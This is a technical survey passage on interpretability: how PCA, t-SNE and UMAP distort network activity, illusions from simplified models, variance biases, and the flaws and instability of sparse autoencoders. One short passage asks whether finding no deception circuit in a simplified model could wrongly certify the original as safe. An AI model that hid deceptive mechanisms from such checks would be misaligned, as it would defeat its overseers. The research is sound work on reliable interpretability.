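PCA would find the three linear dimensions, but it cannot unroll the sheet. With s fixed, the points at t = 2π and t = 4π lie on neighbouring turns of the spiral, about 6 units apart in a straight line but about 60 apart along the sheet. A PCA plot that showed the roll from the side could put them on top of each other, and k-means with few centres could put them in one cluster. A method based on neighbours may recover the flat sheet, but the plot no longer shows that the sheet was rolled. A later neuron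 receives the rolled version, and no weighted sum of the 50 activities equals t.

In an example Perich gives, activity in hundreds of a rat's grid cells, brain cells that help track its location, mostly occupied about six linear dimensions. UMAP revealed that within those six dimensions, the activity lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with only two intrinsic dimensions. Perich argues that no single count of dimensions is best, because the two-dimensional description makes it easier to decode the rat's position and the shape of the torus affects what other brain regions can read from it.

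### Neighbours need room

Two quantities may fit on a flat plot. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) studied the general case in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, with a fairly modest requirement. Pairs of points that are neighbours in the full space must be less than some distance r apart on the plot, and all other pairs must be at least αr apart. The plot may distort distances in any other way.

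Even this can be impossible if one point, the hub, has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. With α = 1, a hub in a plane can have at most five such neighbours, because any two must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the hub. In 768 dimensions, we could place one neighbour along each of 768 perpendicular directions, 0.9r from the hub, and every pair of them would be about 1.27r apart. A two-dimensional plot of these points must either place some neighbours too far from the hub or place some non-neighbours close enough to look like neighbours.

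Snoeck and colleagues proved that, for α = 1, nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among n points need at least about n/15 ordinary Euclidean dimensions, which is more than 660 for 10,000 points. But in a typical pattern, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas researchers normally use short lists of neighbours. When each point has a small fixed number of neighbours, the required dimension grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n. For 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each, their lower bound is less than two dimensions, so it does not rule out a flat plot and is better evidence of how the required dimension grows than of what any particular plot loses.

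The difficulty remains even when the data form clear clusters. Suppose a layer represents 5,000 English sentences and their French translations, and each sentence's only neighbours are its own translation and all the other sentences in its language. If non-neighbours have to be clearly further apart than neighbours, the number of dimensions needed also grows with the logarithm of the number of sentences. A two-dimensional plot could correctly show the languages as separate clusters but lose which sentences are translations of each other. This is compatible with earlier proofs that t-SNE can show well-separated clusters, because those proofs concern the overall grouping, not each point's neighbours.

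### Why t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Those earlier proofs start from data with clear clusters and show that the plot will have them too. A person looking at a plot needs the reverse, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that it fails. The share of similarity that point i gives to point j is

exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, σᵢ is the width of the bell curve for point i, and the sum runs over all the other points. If every squared distance increases by the same constant C, the top and every term in the sum shrink by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The plot stays the same.

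Suppose that points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 2 units apart. If each point then moves √48 units in its own direction, perpendicular to everything else, every squared distance rises by 96, and the two distances become 9.85 and 10. The groups have almost disappeared, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots as before.

Bergam and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. They proved that any clustered dataset has such impostors, with scores arbitrarily close to zero, and constructed one for real measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. Any plot that t-SNE can make could come from a dataset whose squared distances are all within 1% of one another.

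The impostors keep the order of distances, so each point's nearest neighbours are still correct, but the plot doesn't show whether they are much closer than other points or only slightly closer. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can still show the clusters despite it.

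A single hub can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their overall mean. This point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters vanished from the plot. The researchers also tested the language model RoBERTa's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the plot's silhouette score, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade its clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them.

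That absorption matters when an interpreter is looking for rare, unusual inputs. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP had some of the same problems in preliminary tests, though adding a single point changed its output less than it changed t-SNE's.

### Continuous data in pieces

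t-SNE can distort data that needs no flattening. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, applied it to 500 points from two overlapping groups in an ordinary plane. It pushed the points between the groups out to the groups' edges, which made the groups look more separate than they were. At low perplexity it also broke the cloud into small fragments.

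t-SNE and UMAP can split continuous activity into separate islands because they have no fixed formula for turning activity into a position. PCA has one, so a small change in activity moves a point only slightly. t-SNE puts each point where its similarities to other points best match those in the original activity, and that place can jump from one island to another as the activity changes gradually. Liu and colleagues found the same effect with activity from an image classifier, where images that were ambiguous to the classifier landed in well-separated clusters. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this by letting an ambiguous input appear in more than one place, since a single position hides its ties to a second group.

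Such jumps look like the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in language models, but they are much weaker evidence because the plotting method alone can produce them.

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, also used the rolled-up sheet. They placed 2,000 points from one in 50 dimensions and added small amounts of noise. UMAP's output changed more than that of the other methods they tried, and in some runs a continuous strip broke apart. This kind of split can also appear without added noise. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP plots of the same data with the same default settings, and one class looks split in two in only one of them.

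Across five real datasets, Hasan and colleagues found that t-SNE generally preserved neighbours better than UMAP but was still sensitive to small changes. In data on developing worm cells, slight noise made the separate developmental paths in the t-SNE plot spread and partly merge. When the researchers duplicated outliers amounting to 1% of the same data, only one of several developmental paths remained clearly visible in the PCA plot.

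Clustering can also fail on continuous activity, and a plot sometimes helps to reveal this. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for discrete concepts in a network that decodes radio signals. Their clustering method can leave points out, and with the standard settings it left out 59% to 97% of them. When they adjusted the settings to include more, nearly all the points fell into one large group.

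A UMAP plot of the same activity showed a continuous path ordered by the signal-to-noise ratio. This ordering is credible because the ratio is a known property of each input that UMAP was not given, and because conventional receivers also adapt to it gradually. But when the researchers applied UMAP before clustering, they generally got more clusters and more points that belonged to no cluster, and the results were too erratic to rely on.

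### Running the simplified version in the model's place

Measures of distortion show how well a picture matches the activity, but not whether the lost part affects the network's behavior. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simplifying a model's internal vectors in the usual ways, then running the model with the simplified vectors in place of the originals.

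Friedman and colleagues' main test used sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep in training. Each closing bracket had to match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A two-layer transformer learned the task from 200,000 sequences, and they scored it on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

The important step happens in the second layer's attention head, which lets each position take information from earlier ones. It computes a *query* vector for the current position and a *key* vector for each earlier one, and gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query. In two-dimensional plots of the keys and queries, a vector's direction encoded nesting depth and its length encoded position. This pattern closely resembled a human-written algorithm for the task, in which the first layer counts depth and the second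 finds the latest unmatched bracket at the right depth. An interpreter could easily have accepted that algorithm as the explanation and stopped investigating.

Friedman and colleagues instead tested three simplifications:

- **Projection.** They kept only the part of each key and query that lay along the top few singular vectors. These are the directions that capture the most of the vectors' total size, much like principal components. They found these directions from 1,000 training sequences.
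- **k-means.** They replaced each key and query with the centre of its cluster. With 16 clusters, most clusters of queries corresponded largely to nesting depth, so the head could be read as a list of separate cases.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the single best-matching position and none to the others. This applies the on-or-off assumption to attention, and it needs no data to fit.

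| Test sequences | Original model | Projection or k-means | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket structures | Perfect | Close to the original | Close to the original |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Clearly less faithful | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Clearly less faithful | Slightly more accurate than the original |

With four of the 32 dimensions, the projected model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar structures. On new structures, it often failed where the original succeeded. The familiar sequences were also shorter than most, so the researchers separately tested new structures of similar length, and the gap remained.

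The simplified versions often attended to a bracket an even number of steps away from the right one, which suggests that they still represented whether a depth was odd or even but had blurred the exact depth. That was enough for the familiar sequences. An eight-dimensional version accounted for many of the original model's mistakes at familiar depths but did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly. The original may encode greater depths partly along directions that hardly vary in the training data, in which case no plot of training data would show those directions.

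The version with one-hot attention generalised better than the original model, whereas the projected version generalised worse. On deeper sequences, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight but still gave too much to others, which caused mistakes. One-hot attention removed this extra weight and so prevented those mistakes. Someone studying either simplified version would therefore have misjudged how well the original generalised.

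Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They projected one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. It did not fall in this way on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

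The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seemed to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying an arbitrary name requires precise matching, so it plausibly depends on more dimensions than predicting a space or a keyword, where nearby text gives several clues.

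These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Fitting the projection or clusters to more varied data might also narrow the gap. But that requires knowing in advance which new situations matter, and it would not help with one-hot attention, which was not fitted to data. *Position* (2026) recommends similar tests for interpretations in general, because an explanation that identifies a real mechanism should still predict behaviour when the inputs change in ways that break competing shortcuts.

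The problem is more serious when someone uses a simplified model as evidence of safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks whether researchers who find no circuit for deception in a simplified, interpretable model could conclude that the original is safe. The bracket experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because its simplified model matched the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs but lacked something the original used on new ones.

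### Strong signals and important ones

PCA and similar methods treat a signal's share of the variance as a measure of its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this measure fails badly. A small network learned to report two on-or-off properties of its input. One was easy because it could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly and used them in the same way, with each read from its last hidden layer as a separate yes-or-no answer.

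In that layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The first few principal components formed clear clusters for the easy property and barely reflected the hard one. The output depended on only two directions in the layer, so a two-dimensional plot could in principle have shown everything the network used, but the top two principal components were not those directions. Looking at single neurons would also have misled an interpreter, because even neurons that carried information about the hard property usually responded more to the easy one.

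Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first gets a stronger representation. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed. A network can also compute a non-linear property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, and mixing them spreads the signal over more dimensions.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, notes that the natural way to compute the hard property is to add up four on-or-off inputs, which gives an intermediate count from 0 to 4. A network whose inputs and outputs are all on or off may therefore still work best with graded values inside.

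The same bias affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard properties looked more like networks trained on easy ones than like each other. If brains share this bias, a high similarity between a brain and a model could mostly reflect the simplest properties they both represent.

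Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to find. They agree that the easy property they found affects behaviour, but they are concerned about claims to have found everything. Ignoring variance doesn't solve the problem, because many low-variance directions are noise. Experiments that change the activity help confirm a feature's role, but researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to change, so they can miss the same weak features again.

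In principle, a picture of a network's activity could show none of its features. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, so useful computation does not require a readable representation. The method is too slow for many uses, and nothing suggests that ordinary training leads networks to compute this way.

### When a plot is safe to use

Researchers can safely use a plot to form hypotheses if they then test them in the full activation space. If a t-SNE plot shows two islands, they can measure the distances within and between the two groups using all the neurons. For the impostor with distances of 9.85 and 10, this would show how weak the separation is. To test whether a direction encodes some quantity, they can fit a probe to the whole layer and check how well it predicts that quantity for new inputs. The map in the American-cities network passed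 a test of this kind.

Repeating a plot with different settings is a useful first check. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. This catches fragments that depend on one setting, but it cannot catch all exaggeration, because the t-SNE impostors produce the same plots as the original data at every perplexity.

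An untrained network is a useful baseline here too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews studies in which interpretability methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights.

Even with these checks, a missing pattern is not evidence that a feature is absent. The hard property in the experiment above left almost no trace in the top principal components, although the network output it correctly every time. A suspected property should be tested for directly, using labelled inputs and all the neurons, even if every plot of the layer looks the same with and without it.

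## Sparse autoencoders: breaking activity into a finite list of features

Researchers can test directly for a property only if they already suspect that the network represents it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which apply dictionary learning to a layer's activity, are the main tool for finding properties nobody has thought to test for.

### Training an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary,

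z = ReLU(Ex + c),

and the decoder adds up the entries' directions in those proportions:

x̂ = Dz + b.

Column i of the matrix D is the direction of entry i. Classical dictionary learning searches for the best strengths separately for each input. An SAE's encoder computes them in one step, which is much faster but may not give the best strengths for that dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons, for example 32,768 entries for 4,096 neurons.

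Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. In the original design, it minimises the usual dictionary-learning objective, which is the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths. Penalising the number of active entries would be more direct, but a small change in a strength usually leaves that number the same, so training would have no gradient to follow. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

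The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If one feature is present at strength f, the SAE's reading z minimises (f − z)² + λz, which gives z = f − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a reading of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets a reading of 0. Newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps only the k highest strengths, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

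Like other forms of dictionary learning, an SAE does not rely on the separate-units claim but still assumes a finite list of features. Each feature must be one-dimensional, with a single direction and a single strength. An SAE also assumes a weak form of the on-or-off assumption, in which strengths are graded but each feature is off for most inputs.

The idea comes from work on sparse coding in the 1990s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits two 2023 papers, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues, with showing that SAEs trained on small language models find features with clearer single meanings than neurons have. By mid-2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Since then, people have used SAEs to debug deployed language models and to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease that a biological model had learned. If an SAE is poorly tuned, 10% to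 50% of its entries may almost never activate.

### Activity as a sum of manifolds

A single direction with a strength suits a property that is present to some degree. It suits a colour or a date less well, because these vary continuously without simply growing stronger or weaker. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined what SAEs do with such quantities. They describe a layer's activity as

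x = m₁ + m₂ + …,

where each term is a point on a different manifold and only a few manifolds contribute to any one input. If every manifold is a straight ray starting at zero, this is the linear representation hypothesis. The broader version still has a finite list, but the items are shapes.

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In *capture*, a small group of entries spans the flat space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active at every point. A circle around zero lies in a plane, so it needs only two directions if strengths can be negative, or three if they cannot and the bias does not help. An entry in such a group has no meaning by itself, because the position on the circle depends on the entries' relative strengths.

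*Shattering* and *dilution* are both forms of tiling. In shattering, each entry covers one stretch of the manifold, and hardly any two are active together. For example, twelve evenly spaced entries could each cover 30 degrees of the circle, with only one active at a time. They would miss about 2.3% of the squared length, because each arc curves away from its entry's straight direction. With 24 entries, the loss would be 0.6%. In dilution, several entries are active at each point, the active groups overlap and change gradually along the manifold, and there are far more entries than dimensions.

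The sparsity penalty favours tiling when the dictionary has enough entries, because the penalty is smaller for one active entry than for two or three. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a plain circle could slightly reduce their total loss by covering the circle with more entries.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold in a k-dimensional space if it contains k entries that span the space, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two entries have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. This limit is one third for a circle and one seventh for a torus in four dimensions. However, the proof assumes an ideal method for choosing the strengths, not a trained encoder, and the training objective does not directly reward a dictionary for containing such a set of entries.

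### Forty-eight known shapes

To see which of these outcomes training produces, Bhalla and colleagues first built data from known manifolds. They used six versions of each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments. They scaled all 48 shapes to the same average size and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every input was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on two million inputs, allowing between 3 and 25 active entries.

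For each shape, they selected the few entries whose directions best explained its contribution and measured how well those entries alone reconstructed the shape. A shape would count as captured if it scored high with as many entries as it has dimensions. The score was best when about four entries could be active. It was worse with fewer, when unrelated shapes shared entries, and with more, when many redundant entries responded to each point and individual entries became less specific.

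Even the best setting was a compromise, because each input contained four shapes and most shapes need at least two dimensions, so four active entries are too few for every shape to have its whole group active. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the shapes need about 126 dimensions in total and could have fit into the 128 available without overlapping, although their random placement did make them overlap. In a language model, manifolds probably have to share space much more.

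### Colours, years and weekdays in Llama 3.1

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose layers have 4,096 dimensions. They wrote prompts that varied mainly in one quantity, such as "They are {age} years old", and used PCA to plot the activity at the last token. Weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a curved bowl, while ages and temperatures lay along curves with two ends. PCA plots can mislead, but the researchers also changed the activity along some of these shapes and saw the model's outputs change smoothly.

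They used 500 million tokens of text to train SAEs of five designs: the original penalised design, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. Their main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in activity. None of the designs reliably produced compact capture. On average, reconstructions of a manifold kept improving as the researchers added entries to the group, and the improvement levelled off only when the group had many more entries than the manifold needed dimensions.

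Individual entries responded to limited stretches, and several entries covered the same stretch. When the inputs were years, most SAEs had some entries that carried information about the decade and others that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years. Someone labelling a last-digit entry from its top inputs might call it "years ending in 7", which would be accurate but would not reveal the helix. The SAEs kept the geometry but diluted it by spreading it over many partly redundant entries.

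### Regrouping the entries

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many entries, someone has to work out which ones belong together. Comparing their directions is not enough, because entries that span a space can be nearly perpendicular, and so can entries that cover distant stretches of one curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active at the same time, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not, and modelled the probability of a whole pattern as proportional to

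exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of entries.

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between entries i and j after allowing for all the others. If entries A and B each tend to be active with C but have no further connection, their activities are correlated but their coupling is zero. Couplings should be positive among entries that capture a manifold, because the whole group is active together, and negative among entries that shatter one, because each entry excludes the others. An algorithm can then find groups with strong couplings of either sign.

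This worked well on the synthetic shapes, most clearly when about 8 to 16 entries were active. In Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity using three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one entry is active when another is, separated the three manifolds most clearly. Ordinary correlation and the cosine between directions did not separate them as clearly. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

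The comparison of measures used only nine entries, and the method is least reliable under dilution, where it is most needed. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings, so the groups have unclear boundaries, and an entry that takes part in several manifolds can join groups that should be separate. Two unrelated concepts may also have a direct coupling because they often appear in the same text. The model uses only whether entries are active, so it can indicate which ones form a manifold but not always where an input lies on it. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping a workaround until there are methods that look for manifolds from the start.

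They also suggest that manifolds explain several known faults of SAEs. The evidence for this varies from fault to fault.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. This can be helpful. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an entry for "bank" splits into one for financial institutions and one for rivers. Splitting can also produce entries that only detect particular words. A common test for splitting, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), starts with the entry that best predicts the first letter of a token. If adding another entry raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, the letter counts as split.

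Manifolds explain some splitting. A continuous quantity has no natural number of pieces, so a longer dictionary can always divide it more finely, as with the circle divided into 12 and then 24 arcs. But discrete concepts also split. An entry for "bank" can split into the word's two meanings, which are not neighbouring points on a curve, and an SAE can give each coloured shape its own entry even when colour and shape are both discrete.

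In *feature absorption*, a general entry fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature because a more specific entry already represents that feature. For example, an entry for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because the entry for "short" already includes the information about the first letter. Sparsity alone can cause this. Suppose the general feature lies along g, the specific one along a perpendicular direction s, and s never occurs without g. If both are present at strength 1, separate entries need two active strengths that add up to 2. A combined entry along (g + s)/√2 reproduces the same activity with one strength of 1.41. The combined entry scores better under every common sparsity rule, even though it makes the general entry an unreliable detector. This may be one reason why the regions of SAE entries rarely matched first letters in Gemma 2.

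Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a related case, in which one shared entry replaces several specific ones. Suppose k specific concepts from one family, such as fruits, are active together, and each differs from what they share by an amount α. With a penalty of λ for each active entry, separate entries cost kλ. One shared entry costs λ plus an error of kα². Sharing is therefore cheaper when

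λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For two concepts with α = 0.3, this threshold is 0.18. In synthetic data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 conditions.

None of these calculations involves a curve, so the manifold account adds little to the explanation of absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the way SAEs apply sparsity to each input separately, so training does not push them to use the same entries consistently across related inputs. More training data does not seem to help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption, which suggests that the problem lies in the objective.

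### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If a network used a definite list of features and SAEs recovered it, two SAEs trained on the same activity should find the same entries. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only about 30% of entries matched between runs. The entries also depend on the amount of training data. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 2% of the entries learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. SAEs trained on far less than the full data reconstructed the activity almost as accurately, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that the entries are reproducible.

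Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted an entry as recurring if another run had one with a cosine of at least 0.7. Entries that recurred in at least 95% of the other runs were stable, and those that recurred in at most 5% were unstable. The results depended heavily on the sparsity rule, as these SAEs with about 60 active entries show:

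| SAE design | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK entries, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Individual unstable entries rarely recurred from run to run, but together they covered much the same low-dimensional space each time, so they were not simply noise.

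Gerasimov and colleagues created data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Entries for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because different sets of directions could describe the same plane.

This supports part of the manifold account. If several dictionaries can describe the same shape equally well, which one an SAE learns may depend on its random starting weights. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that, in Llama, SAEs of different designs had very different entries but organised the points of a given manifold in similar ways. However, the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane were ordinary directions, so this instability does not require a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their results do not prove that every unstable entry arises this way.

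A separate cause affects the entries that appear most important. Many language models have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few neurons at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction, v. An SAE can reconstruct an amount a of v with one entry along v. It can also use two entries along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, each at strength 0.71a, where u is any perpendicular direction, because the u parts cancel. TopK limits only the number of active entries, so it does little to favor the one-entry solution, and u can differ between runs.

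If a researcher then removes one of the two entries to test its importance, the cancellation fails and the model's predictions get much worse. The entry looks important because the SAE used a pair of entries where a single one would do. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. A small penalty on the strengths favours the single entry, since the pair needs 1.41 times the total strength. Adding this penalty raised the share of the top 50 with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

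This can be reconciled with another of Gerasimov and colleagues' findings, that unstable entries have little effect on the model. They removed large random samples of entries, and only about 1% of the entries in use share the massive direction, so stable entries can matter more on average even if the very top of the ranking is unreliable. When Delisle and Tan removed the massive direction before training, most of the top 50 entries recurred, but only 44% to 68% of all entries did.

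### What the sum leaves out

The part of the activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct is sometimes called dark matter. Standard scores can hide how large it is. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total share missed ≈ (1 − w) × share missed in all other directions.

Delisle and Tan report that their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the largest direction. Across the models they tested, standard SAEs with 64 active entries missed 12% to 33% of this remaining variance. These SAEs still did better than PCA with the same number of components.

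Manifolds could account for some of this error, because straight directions approximate a curve imperfectly. But the error on the circle shrank as it was divided into more arcs, so a longer dictionary can reduce the error that comes from curvature alone. Some of the error also seems to come from ordinary directions that the SAE never learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left less error, and what remained was harder to predict from a weighted sum of the activity, apparently because the general SAEs had too few dictionary entries for medical features.

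### The strong feature hypothesis

If an SAE misses some of a model's activity, researchers can train a larger one. Whether this could ever give a complete account depends on whether the strong feature hypothesis is true. That hypothesis combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that people can understand what each direction means. Few researchers defend it outright, but plans to understand a model by listing all its features depend on something close to it.

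Critics argue that a longer list of features is not necessarily a better explanation. A dictionary with one entry for every input in a dataset could reconstruct the activity perfectly without explaining it. An entry may also play a part in the network's computation without representing anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might use one too. Someone who looked at the texts that activate the counter might find no common subject, because its meaning depends on the procedure that uses it.

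Some knowledge may have no entry in the list of features. A network that plays chess has to move knights legally, but it need not contain a direction for the rule. Many small circuits could together produce legal moves, just as people can follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Not every ability can depend on an explicit representation, because using a representation is itself an ability and would then require another representation, and so on without end. Even when the list does contain an entry, such as one for Arabic, it shows that the network records the language but not whether it recognises it from the alphabet alone or by using grammar.

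The evidence from manifolds counts against the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction. A defender could allow features to be circles or helices, but that would make the hypothesis harder to test unless they also limited which shapes are allowed.

SAEs can still be useful if the hypothesis is rejected. An incomplete list of separate features can still lead researchers to a mechanism, as happened with the features that track line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and similarly concluded that a reusable set of features can help researchers make discoveries beyond the tasks they define in advance. For a property that researchers can already name, a probe trained on labelled examples is often more direct.

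### Structure of the data or of the model

Even a complete dictionary may describe patterns in the data that the model never uses, because an SAE learns from a layer's activity without any information about what later layers do with it. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the training data, but it processes the two numbers as if they were unrelated. The activity will follow the curve, and an SAE may learn entries that each cover a small part of it. Those entries would describe the data accurately but provide no information about the network's computation.

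The way a network computes can also create misleading patterns. Suppose a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons approximates x², and the next layer uses only that sum. As x changes, the activity of the ten neurons traces a bent path through ten dimensions. An SAE might learn a dictionary entry for each stretch of the path, and each entry would seem to mean something like "x is between 2 and 3". The dictionary might not include the only direction the next layer uses. A researcher could find that direction in the weights of this small example, but it would be much harder to find in a layer that computes thousands of functions with shared neurons.

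Bhalla and colleagues partly answer criticisms based on geometry. They argue that an SAE that reconstructs activity well must preserve its geometry, because the decoder can rebuild the original points from the strengths. The remaining question is whether the entries organise that geometry in a way people can use. The argument holds when reconstruction is good, but the SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested missed a substantial part of the activity. Preserving the geometry also doesn't establish that the model uses it, which takes evidence from outside the activity.

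Some methods include such evidence. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a block of the network from the block's input, so its entries have to describe what the block does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends transcoders for this purpose but shows that they can be incomplete. When researchers entirely replaced the main non-linear blocks of an 18-layer model with a transcoder that spans several layers, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.

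### How researchers assess SAEs in late 2026

Researchers used to judge SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activity with few active entries. Lamsiyah and colleagues now separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers the true features where these are known, whether descriptions of its entries predict when they are active, whether the entries correspond to steps the model takes, and whether they are useful for a task. An SAE that does well on one of these may do poorly on another.

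The number of known features an SAE recovers can depend sharply on its settings. In one synthetic test with 128 true features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when 20 entries could be active and 23.4% when 50 could. With a real model, nobody knows how many entries should be active.

A high score for an entry's description does not establish that the entry reflects something the model learned, so scores need to be compared with those from networks or SAEs that have learned little. Gerasimov and colleagues found that entries from an SAE trained on a random, untrained GPT-2 could still receive high description scores, although few of those entries recurred between runs. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

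SAEBench, a standard set of tests, covers reconstruction, absorption, descriptions and the effects of changing entries. The results often conflict. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activity chosen for variety instead of a random sample, description scores rose in 79% of comparisons, but random samples gave better reconstruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting how many entries are inactive, duplicated or unstable, and treating the result as one workable decomposition, not as the model's true features.

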